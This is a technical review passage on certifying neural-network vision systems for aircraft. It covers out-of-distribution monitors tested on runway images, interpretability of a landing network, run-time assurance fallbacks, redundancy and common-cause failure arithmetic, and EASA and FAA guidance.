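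A simpler method groups similar training images and records the smallest and largest value of each feature in each group. These ranges form a "box" for each group, and the method rejects any image that falls outside all the boxes. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out training images that the network gets wrong, because they enlarge the boxes. In their tests, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably increasing false rejections.

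### Scores from the network's output

The monitor that needs the least computation rejects outputs with a low confidence score. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into shares that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 6 for "vehicle" and 1 for "person" give "vehicle" a share of 99.3%. Scores of 1 and −4 give the same share, although the network responded much more weakly. An alternative is the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. It is about 6 in the first case and 1 in the second. Monitors can also check whether boxes jump or flicker from one image to the next, or use the predicted position errors.

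Methods that score detections cannot flag an object that the detector ignores, because that object has no score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the standard benchmark for unfamiliar objects in object detection. In one of its image sets, the detector reported nothing in 59% of the images, so the published results for monitors left those images out. They also found that detectors often mistake objects that resemble a known class for that class, and are more likely to overlook objects that resemble nothing known. A detector might therefore report an unfamiliar service vehicle as an aircraft and ignore a tarpaulin, and a monitor that scores detections could catch only the first mistake.

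### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on runway detection: the landing-cone check, the image-property check and feature boxes. They ran a small version of YOLOv5 on LARD's 2,212 synthetic test images. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it made any miss or false alarm, and required an IoU of at least 0.7 for a match. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

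They use three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain counts images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. The residual hazard counts those on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost counts those on which the network is right and the monitor rejects. The last column of this table follows from the others:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
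|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Landing cone and feature boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other and that all three together catch about half of the errors. But they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass all three checks.

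The image-property check did little better than chance on these images. The network was wrong on 21% of the images the check rejected, compared with 20% of all images. The check also rejected 19% of the test set, far more than expected from a cut-off near 1% for each property. The 22 training runways probably don't cover the normal range of brightness and texture at other airports. The landing-cone check did about as badly, but the comparison is unfair because a system should not be used outside its ODD even when the network is right. Only the feature boxes clearly singled out errors, as the network was wrong on 38% of the images they rejected.

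The results change when the images are degraded:

| Test images | Network wrong | Image properties: rejects | Image properties: residual hazard | Feature boxes: rejects | Feature boxes: residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 95% | 1% | 17% | 21% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 19% | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 77% |

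The image-property check rejects nearly all images in strong fog, although the network is still right on 71% of those images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, and fog is outside their ODD. The blur is more worrying. It nearly doubles the network's errors, yet the check rejects no more images than it does without the blur, presumably because the blur barely changes the four properties.

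With strong noise, the feature boxes do worse than chance. The detector is wrong on only 36% of the images they reject, compared with 89% of those they accept. The likely reason is the gap that Montoya and colleagues describe, in which noise makes the detector miss the runway and leaves no features to compare with the boxes.

### The cost of rejecting good images

At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of images rejects 360 an hour. At the 95% acceptance rate in Lee and colleagues' tests, it would reject 1,800 familiar images an hour. The three monitors on the runway images would reject about 11,200 images an hour on which the network was right. Dario and colleagues conclude that this level of availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

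The fewer errors a network makes, the larger the share of its monitor's rejections that are false. At 10 images a second, a network that is wrong on one image in 10,000 makes 3.6 errors an hour. If a monitor catches all of these errors but also rejects 1% of the other images, only about one in 100 of its rejections is correct.

A tracker can bridge 360 rejections scattered over an hour. But the same 1% could come from one approach in 100 on which low sun or an unusual runway causes the monitor to reject every image. The aircraft would then have to complete that approach without the vision system or abandon it.

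Loosening the threshold reduces false rejections but lets more errors through. Guérin and colleagues used the best threshold for each test, which they could find only because they knew the right answers. A developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies this choice and also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar images.

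### Splitting a landing network into interpretable parts

A feature distance can show that an image is unusual, but not what is unusual about it. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to break the features into parts that a person can recognise. Their network, like the earlier landing network from Stanford and Airbus, locates the four runway corners by averaging positions in a cropped image. It divides the crop into 256 patches and calculates 384 features for each. A final stage with only about 1,500 weights turns these features into corner positions, so most of the processing must happen before that stage, when the network calculates the features. On test images from LARD 2.0, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the average was 4.4.

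A single feature rarely has a clear meaning. Sparse dictionary learning assumes instead that the features z of a patch are the sum of a few patterns from a fixed list:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x values different from zero

Each pattern d is an "atom", and x is how strongly it is present. The algorithm starts with rough atoms and finds the best combination of eight for each patch. It then adjusts the atoms so that these combinations fit the patches better, and repeats both steps. The resulting dictionary accounted for over 90% of the variation in the features.

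To separate content from style, they compared how often each atom was active in image patches from four sources: X-Plane, Google Earth, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. An atom active in about 2% of patches from every source probably represents something all four show, such as a runway edge. One active in 8% of patches from one source and none from the others probably represents the look of that source. For each atom, they divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. The result is about 0.04 for an atom with rates of 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.0% and 2.1%, and 1.7 for one with rates of 8%, 0%, 0% and 0%. They labelled the half of the atoms with the lowest values "content" and the other half "style". In a selection of the patches that activated content atoms most strongly, they saw threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines.

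They then estimated how much the final stage relies on each atom by multiplying the atom's effect on the output by its average strength. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total.

The same atoms can serve as a monitor. Valentin and colleagues trained a simple formula that starts by assuming an image is unusable and raises its score for each relevant atom present. It needed only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them content atoms. When given two random crops, one with a runway and one without, it scored the runway crop higher 96% of the time. They also call the rejected images out-of-model-scope, but use the term to mean that the network has not detected the features it relies on, whether or not its output is wrong.

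### How strong the interpretability evidence is

Valentin and colleagues present this as the first concrete evidence of the kind that EASA's guidance on learning assurance requires about a network's internal representation. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model and its data. The work gives a reviewer something to inspect, but its numbers do not fully support the claim.

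Splitting the atoms at the median labels half of them as content in any network, even a bad one. The 82% may also partly result from the method. Rarely active atoms tend to have more uneven rates, so more of them fall in the style half, where their low activity gives them little weight. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, had errors about 70% larger but relied on content atoms almost as much, at 80%. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't explain the difference in performance.

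"Content" here means only that an atom is about equally active in all four sources. If all four show clear skies, an atom for clear sky counts as content, as the study also notes. Cima and colleagues describe a mistake that the split would probably not reveal. A network trained to find aircraft reported a traffic cone as a helicopter, apparently because the rotor of the helicopter in its training images sits on a similar triangular part. An atom for that triangle would be active in any source that shows the helicopter, so it would count as content.

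The monitor's test was also easy. Its negative examples were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so it showed only that the atoms can distinguish images with a runway from images without one. It does not show whether the monitor would reject a parallel taxiway, which also has tarmac edges, or a runway in fog. Even on this easy test, 96% is weaker than it sounds. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of runway images would catch only 56% of those without a runway.

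Cima and colleagues recommend using such methods to look for signs that a network misuses its data, and warn that applying them blindly can create false confidence. Dictionary learning suits this use well. An atom that responds to one simulator's textures and strongly affects the output is a good reason to change the training data, but finding no such atom does not establish an upper limit on how often the network will miss a runway.

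### Why a monitor needs assurance of its own

Developers can only test a monitor on unfamiliar images they have thought of. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) notes that most studies use images that barely resemble the training data, so monitors score better than they would on harder, more realistic images.

*Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) shows the difficulty in aviation. Its detector was trained on part of Amazon's airborne data, with computer renderings of five 3D models as examples of unfamiliar objects, and tested on 332 renderings of three other models. With only three models in the test, even if the detector had recognised all of them as unfamiliar, its miss rate for new kinds of object could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The familiar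 objects came from real photographs, so the detector could also have succeeded partly by telling renderings from photographs.

The probability of an undetected failure depends on the monitor as well as the network. If one approach in 1,000 involves unfamiliar conditions, the network fails on half of those, and the monitor misses 10% of these failures, there will be one undetected failure in 20,000 approaches. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30 independent failures, all caught by the monitor, to support a 10% miss rate, and about 300 to support 1%. These failures must also resemble those that will occur in operation.

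The severity class of a failure can depend on whether the monitor detects it. In Cima and colleagues' analysis of a system that warns pilots of traffic, wrong guidance is a minor failure condition if the system detects the fault and tells the crew, but hazardous if it doesn't and another aircraft is on a collision course. In a fully autonomous aircraft, misleading traffic detection is catastrophic.

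For this reason, they want the combination of network, tracker and out-of-distribution monitor to have a high assurance level, and ask developers to quantify how often the monitor will miss unfamiliar data. In their view, a trusted monitor cannot generally make up for an unproven network, because recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. If a monitor has to be that complex, they argue, developers can probably build a more reliable system by improving the network.

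## Backup sensors, trusted fallbacks and the pilot

If developers can't prove that a network is right often enough, they can design the rest of the aircraft so that its mistakes do less harm. In one such design, called run-time assurance, a monitor hands control from the network to a simpler, trusted function when the network stops performing well. The applicant then mainly has to prove that the monitor and the trusted function work, and the network only has to be good enough that handovers are rare.

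In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a revision of the industry standard for this design. The trusted parts need the same assurance level as the task the network performs, so if steering requires DAL A, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet DAL A. For every condition in which the network is meant to work, the designer must also check that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

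This only helps if monitoring is easier than the original task, and Cima and colleagues say it may not be. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that flying a planned route is far more complex than predicting whether the aircraft will be safe for the next few moments. That is plausible for navigation but less so for noticing that a vision system has missed a truck.

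### A taxiing aircraft can stop

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applied the design to a network that steers an aircraft along a centreline. Cofer works at Collins Aerospace, and the project used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

Three monitors calculate the distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity over time. Another finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection, and takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate. If neither works, an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. A selector uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence.

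Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute, so the line-finding monitor regularly resets the GPS position. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial monitor can only bridge short gaps.

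The switching rule chooses between three commands, NORMAL, SLOW and HALT, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it is pointing 10 degrees away from the line, it moves another 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it moves only about half a metre sideways. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, which helps decide when the aircraft can return to normal speed.

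These monitors can catch the lasting error from the taxiing example, because an accurate GPS monitor would measure a 3-metre offset where the network estimates zero.

Cofer tested the design, apparently in simulation, with networks that were deliberately trained badly. One network trained only on morning images had to steer at 16:00, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases, and Cofer concludes that the design can keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. He reports no failure rates, so the tests show that the mechanism works against these defects but not how often it would fail. The developers generated the selector and the switching logic from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct, but the proofs do not cover the accuracy of the GPS or the brakes.

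Stopping is also risky, because an aircraft that halts on an active runway becomes an obstacle for others. Cofer therefore lists avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway as a safety requirement. The monitors check only the aircraft's position, so if the network is steering perfectly but a truck is parked on the centreline, the command stays at NORMAL.

### In flight, the fallback has to fly

An aircraft in the air can't halt, so its recovery function has to fly it somewhere safe. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes such a design for avoiding other aircraft. A neural network plans one new route and a conventional backup planner plans another. Trusted software predicts where each route would take the aircraft, compares this with the other aircraft's predicted path and selects a plan that keeps them well apart. Demonstrations used a test aircraft and a second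 aircraft as the intruder, and included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper on this work by Collins and Boeing engineers, *Flight test of a collision avoidance neural network with run-time assurance*.

The network in these demonstrations received the intruder's position by automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B) and did not process images. Aircraft using ADS-B transmit their own position, usually from satellite navigation. NASA has also flown run-time assurance on drones. Ancel (2024) describes tests in which it ran independently of the unproven autopilot and could start an emergency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

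During an approach, the fallback for a vision system is usually a go-around, which doesn't require a view of the runway. After touchdown, the aircraft is moving too fast to stop at once and still needs steering. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study that is not FAA policy, analyses a hypothetical system for this phase. It classes both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so switching off a network when its output is in doubt is not a safe response.

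One design has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management computer is required to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. During those ten cycles, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would cover 60 metres if the system ran at ten cycles a second, and up to 600 metres if it ran at one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded. The requirement doesn't specify what steers the aircraft after the announcement.

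### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues use a design called a safety net for collision-avoidance advice. It needs no fallback because a lookup table corrects the network's known errors. The system checks the table first and uses the network only if the input isn't in the table. Even a poor network gives correct answers this way, but it needs a larger table.

Neural networks paired with correction tables were tested on simplified versions of a future collision-avoidance system. The full table of advice needs at least 4 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes. The network for turns was right on 99.65% of inputs, and the one for climbs and descents on 97.77%. With its correction table, the first needs about 5 megabytes and the second about 223. The real system has far more possible inputs, so these sizes are not estimates for an operational version.

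The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. In operation, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. The turning system lists bearings 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft 5,000 feet away could be almost 400 feet to the side of the position the system uses. The study also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position and that the pilot checks each instruction before following it.

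A safety net can't cover every possible camera image, since even the tiny TaxiNet image has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. It could still take a vision system's position estimate as input and guarantee the right advice for that position, but it couldn't guarantee that the estimate is correct.

### Two channels and their shared causes

Adding a second, independent channel is the most familiar way to reduce what each one must achieve. If two channels each miss one encounter in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same encounter once in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). If a share β of the misses has a common cause that affects both channels, the joint rate is

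β × 10⁻³ + ((1 − β) × 10⁻³)²

With β = 5%, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 times the independent rate. The last column assumes one encounter per 10,000 flight hours and that nothing else prevents the accident:

| Misses with a common cause | Both channels miss, per encounter | Accidents per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
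| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

A common cause behind just 1% of the misses is enough to exceed the 10⁻⁹ limit for a catastrophic condition. Adding a third channel doesn't help if the same cause affects it too.

Measuring β takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that β is below 5% takes about 60 encounters that one channel missed, with the other channel catching all of them. If the first channel misses one encounter in 1,000, collecting those 60 misses takes about 60,000 encounters. Showing that β is below 0.1% takes about 3 million, as many as testing directly for a joint miss rate of one in a million. Designers therefore usually use the physics of the sensors to argue that the channels fail independently.

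That argument is weak for three cameras with similar networks. The network that Paul and colleagues studied had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. If all three channels use it, darkness makes all three less accurate at once. They could even agree on the same wrong position, in which case the disagreement rule would not raise an alarm. Paul and colleagues call their redundancy a simple notional example and leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability.

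### What other sensors can detect

A different type of sensor has fewer causes of failure in common with a camera, but also detects different things:

| Source | Can detect | Can't reliably detect | Problems in common with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Aircraft and trucks in darkness and fog, with distance and closing speed | Painted lines, small debris, sometimes people | Objects hidden behind others |
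| Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | The shape of solid objects by day and night | Distant, very thin or very dark objects | Fog, heavy rain, a dirty window |
| Map and satellite position | The aircraft's position relative to runways, lines and signs in any weather | Any obstacle, or a recent change to the airport | Almost none |
| Broadcast position (ADS-B) | Equipped aircraft and vehicles in any weather | Anything that doesn't broadcast or broadcasts a wrong position | Almost none |

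The last two sources share a weakness with each other, because jamming of satellite navigation can disable both.

A second sensor provides redundancy only for obstacles that both can detect. If a camera and an ADS-B receiver each miss one broadcasting obstacle in 1,000, independently, but 20% of obstacles don't broadcast, the joint miss rate is

0.8 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.2 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

That is 200 times the rate for broadcasting obstacles alone, and almost all of it comes from obstacles that only the camera could have detected.

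### SURF-A, an alert without cameras

Honeywell's SURF-A (Surface Alerts) warns pilots of traffic on a runway without using cameras. Honeywell Aerospace's *SURF-A Adds Critical Runway Safety Protection* explains that the system compares the aircraft's GPS position, speed and direction with ADS-B traffic on a detailed airport map. AIN's *Honeywell Expands Runway Safety Toolset with Surf-A Certification in Sight* describes SURF-A as a software upgrade for ground-proximity warning units that many aircraft already carry. SURF-A warns of a collision risk within about 30 seconds, with calls such as "traffic on runway".

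In August 2025, Honeywell used its Boeing 757 and a Gulfstream to recreate two near-collisions, one at Austin in fog and one at New York's JFK airport. The crew received an alert both times. In the JFK test, the alert came while the crossing aircraft was still hard to see, and the crew had ample time to react.

SURF-A was not yet certified in the summer of 2026. Honeywell Aerospace expected certification on the Boeing 757, 737 NG and 737 MAX by the end of the year. In 2024, Honeywell had projected approval within 12 to 18 months, according to AIN. Aeromexico announced in July 2026 that it intends to install SURF-A on its fleet of more than 100 Boeing 737s.

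Honeywell Aerospace mentions LaGuardia among the incidents that have raised concern about runway safety. But the fire truck there had no transponder, so SURF-A would have received no broadcast from it. The airport could fix this by fitting transponders to its vehicles. People, animals and debris will still not broadcast, and a camera would be most useful for detecting those obstacles.

### The pilot as a barrier

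Alerting pilots directly saves the time a controller needs to notice a conflict and radio them, but the time left can still be short. At LaGuardia, the jet was about 130 feet up when the controller cleared the trucks to cross. On a normal approach, that is about 12 seconds before touchdown, and the collision came about seven seconds after touchdown. No system could have given 30 seconds' warning, because the conflict began only about 19 seconds before the collision.

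Braking after touchdown would not have been enough either. An aircraft braking from 128 knots at 3 metres per second squared needs more than 700 metres to stop, and the crossing was about 440 metres away. An alert would have had to come early enough for the crew to understand it, the engines to reach full power and the aircraft to go around. Honeywell's demonstrations do not measure how quickly a surprised crew would react, because its pilots had coordinated each encounter in advance.

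When the vision system misses an obstacle, it gives the pilots nothing to react to. They can catch the miss only if they keep looking outside as carefully as they would without the system, which becomes harder the more they trust it. In an invented example, a crew working alone misses one truck in 100. Adding a system that misses one in 1,000 would reduce the joint miss rate to one in 100,000 if the misses were independent. If the crew relaxes and overlooks half the trucks that the system misses, the joint rate is one in 2,000, still better than the crew alone. But if the same relaxed crew relies on a system that misses one truck in ten, the joint rate is one in 20, five times the crew's rate without the system.

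If the system only advises the crew, the applicant can argue for a lower severity class, and so a lower DAL. If the system misses a truck, the crew are in principle no worse off than in an aircraft without it. This argument holds only if the flight would be acceptable without the system and the crew keep watching as carefully as they would without it. The applicant therefore can't also use the system to justify taxiing in thicker fog or flying with one fewer pilot. False alarms still need a separate analysis.

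A system is not advisory just because a human can override it. Paul and colleagues assume DAL A for their runway alignment system even when a human can take over, because a wrong steering command at landing speed leaves very little time to intervene. Cofer's 2023 proposal for first steps also separates low-risk from critical uses. He would accept a network tested as a black box if its failure would have only minor effects. For levels up to DAL A, he would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images.

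## What European and US authorities ask for

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished writing rules for trained networks. Both want the first networks they approve to do jobs where a mistake causes limited harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as working top-down, with general guidance before the first approvals, and the FAA as working bottom-up from individual applications.

EASA's central idea is learning assurance. In its original reasoning, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), assurance should shift to the data and the training because the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform well enough on new data. EASA later defined learning assurance as all planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements at a specified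 level of performance, generalise, and withstand disturbances.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each program, the code is at the bottom, and the right side runs up through the tests at each level. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which turns the drawing into a W. For a system that warns the crew of people and vehicles on a taxiway, the steps would be roughly these:

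1. Engineers write the system requirement, for instance that the crew gets a warning at least 15 seconds before reaching an obstacle. They grade the effects of a miss and a false alarm, which sets the DAL.
2. They pass part of this requirement down to the "machine learning constituent", which is the trained model plus the processing of its inputs and outputs. They define the ODD and turn the 15 seconds into something a tester can measure. At a taxiing speed of 10 metres per second, that could be the share of encounters in which the detector finds the obstacle before it is 150 metres away.
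3. They collect and label images, check them against the ODD and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They train the network, compare versions on the validation set and freeze the weights of the best one.
5. They test the frozen model on the test set.
6. They convert the model for the flight computer, using the existing standards for software and hardware, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
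7. They test the converted model on the flight computer, and then the whole system with its camera, tracker and display.

Steps 3 to 5 have no equivalent in conventional software development. The process in EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* also includes an independent check of the data and the learning after the model is built.

The conversion in step 6 can change what the system detects. Training computers often store each weight with 32 bits, while a flight computer may use only 8. If this lowers a distant truck's score from 0.502 to 0.497, a system with a detection threshold of 0.5 will miss it. Later changes to the flight computer can have similar effects, so EASA wants an impact analysis for each one and doesn't let the earlier approval carry over automatically.

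The ODD also has to substitute for traceability. EASA calls the description of operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper. An auditor can't trace a detector's box around a truck to a written rule, but can check that the image came from conditions the developer had declared and tested. This check is much weaker than tracing, since a detector can be wrong inside its ODD.

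### Evidence that an obstacle detector could offer

EASA expects applicants to define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled their data must be, and to verify that the data meet those requirements. A developer could count the independent encounters with each type of obstacle, light and surface in the ODD. A second team could also relabel part of the test set without seeing the original labels. If it labels 3,000 objects and the first team missed none of them, the share of missing labels is below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Missing labels are especially harmful in a test set because, if the model fails to detect a person nobody labelled, the test won't record the failure. The developer must also keep records that link each version of the model to its raw data and training runs.

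EASA asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning upper limits on how much worse the detector could do on new images. Bounds based on a network's complexity don't help with detectors of practical size. A developer can instead count misses over independent encounters at airports that were not in the training data and calculate a confidence limit on the miss rate. That limit is valid only if the test encounters resemble those in operation, so the evidence about the data has to show that they do.

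Robustness covers both small disturbances of the image and abnormal conditions. Mathematical proofs could supply some of the evidence for a small network and small changes in pixel values. For a full-size detector, the developer would have to rely mainly on tests with noise, blur, fog and a dirty lens. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal proofs, runtime monitors and automatically generated tests among the methods still being explored as acceptable means of compliance. An applicant should therefore get EASA's agreement before relying on them.

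EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand why the network produced an output. They could use heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a detection, or the kind of feature dictionary that Valentin and colleagues built for a landing network. The crew need information they can use in a few seconds. A pilot about to touch down can't use a heat map, but can use a symbol showing a truck's position or a clear warning that the system can't be trusted in the present light. EASA doesn't require applicants to explain a network completely, which nobody could do for a deep detector, but where they can't, it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

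The recorded data must support safety monitoring in use, the applicant's continuing safety assessment, and accident investigation. A detector would need to record its boxes, scores, tracks and alerts, along with the decisions of any monitor. Saving images only when there is an alert would reduce storage but lose the images where the detector should have raised an alert and didn't. At ten images a second and half a megabyte per image, recording every image takes 18 gigabytes an hour.

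### AI levels and the limit at DAL C

EASA grades a system on two separate scales. The DAL depends on how much harm a failure could do, and the AI level on how much the system decides by itself. EASA (2026) describes levels 0 to 3 in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and the concept papers divide the upper three further. The taxiing examples here are invented:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
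|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | Counts vehicles in recorded video |
| 1A | Adds to what the crew can perceive | Marks a truck on the display |
| 1B | Helps the crew choose an action | Suggests stopping for the truck |
| 2A | Acts automatically towards the crew's goal, and the crew can override it | Brakes for the truck while a pilot steers |
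| 2B | Works with the crew towards a shared goal | Shares the taxiing with the crew and discusses when to cross a runway |
| 3A | Decides by itself, and a person can step in when alerted | Taxis with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides by itself, with no person involved | Taxis with no supervisor |

EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050, according to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

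EASA's limit on criticality is more restrictive than its AI levels. EASA will initially accept a machine-learning component only if it contains no items at DAL A or B and developers train it on labelled data before it enters service. Applicants can't lower the DAL just by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. A detector that brakes automatically could therefore have an AI level that the guidance covers but still be excluded because of its DAL.

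Bezzecchi and colleagues explain the exclusion by the lack of operational experience and accepted assurance methods. The statistics of testing point to a similar limit. If an aircraft meets an obstacle once every 10,000 flight hours, these are the miss rates that would keep the system within the limit for each severity class:

| If a miss is | Limit per flight hour | Highest acceptable miss rate | Encounters needed, without a miss |
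|---|---|---|---|
| Major (DAL C) | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 30 |
| Hazardous (DAL B) | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Catastrophic (DAL A) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 300,000 |

The calculation leaves out the chance that pilots notice the obstacle themselves, because the "major" grade already accounts for it. A developer could stage 30 encounters in a few days and 3,000 with great effort, but could not stage 300,000. At a busy airport with an obstacle every 100 hours, even DAL C would require 3,000 encounters.

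### What is binding and what is still a draft

The existing aircraft safety rules, including the probability limits for failure conditions, are binding. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024, is also binding. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements will apply to aircraft through aviation rules that EASA is still drafting.

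| Document | Date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding by itself |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Strategy, without detailed certification rules |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance, with comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard |
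| Second EASA NPA | Planned for 2026 | Would connect the proposed rules to existing ones |

Issue 02 has more force than its status suggests. EASA says it can refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, which sets out how a particular project must deal with a certification question. EASA can also set special conditions where the ordinary rules have a gap. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on such a condition. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes EASA's framework and finds the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate. Issue 02 is also the basis for EASA's new rules, according to the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

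In notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft rule published for comment, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in every part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale that the second notice will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. That notice was not among the recent documents EASA listed for the September 2026 conference.

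120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on a blog about drone rules, summarises the NPA. The NPA covers levels 1 and 2, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning in operation, and sets assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft industry standard, equates AL3 with DAL C. If the NPA uses the same scale, AL2 would correspond to DAL B, one step beyond what EASA accepts now. In the earlier obstacle-detector example, that step would require a hundred times as many encounters.

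According to EASA (2026), proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge). It also adds level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. According to the mefby post, a remote person can step in at this level when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" can replace the human supervisor.

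The post also describes a "net safety benefit" proposal. Certification has traditionally considered only the effects of a system's failure and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. A taxiway warning system is an obvious candidate, but its developer would first have to show that it prevents more accidents than its false alarms cause.

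Issue 03 also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. The mefby post gives few details, but a detector could process images without showing the crew anything. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 30 encounters a year at the earlier rate. If the detector missed none, one year of data would be just enough for the DAL C example. The same fleet would need a century to collect enough for DAL B.

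### The FAA's case-by-case approach

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA says AI systems are difficult to assure because they reach their performance "by learning rather than design", without the engineering principles that normally guide designers. It wants applicants to use existing safety processes and add new methods only where those processes clearly fall short. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It will start with learned AI and low-risk functions, and experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

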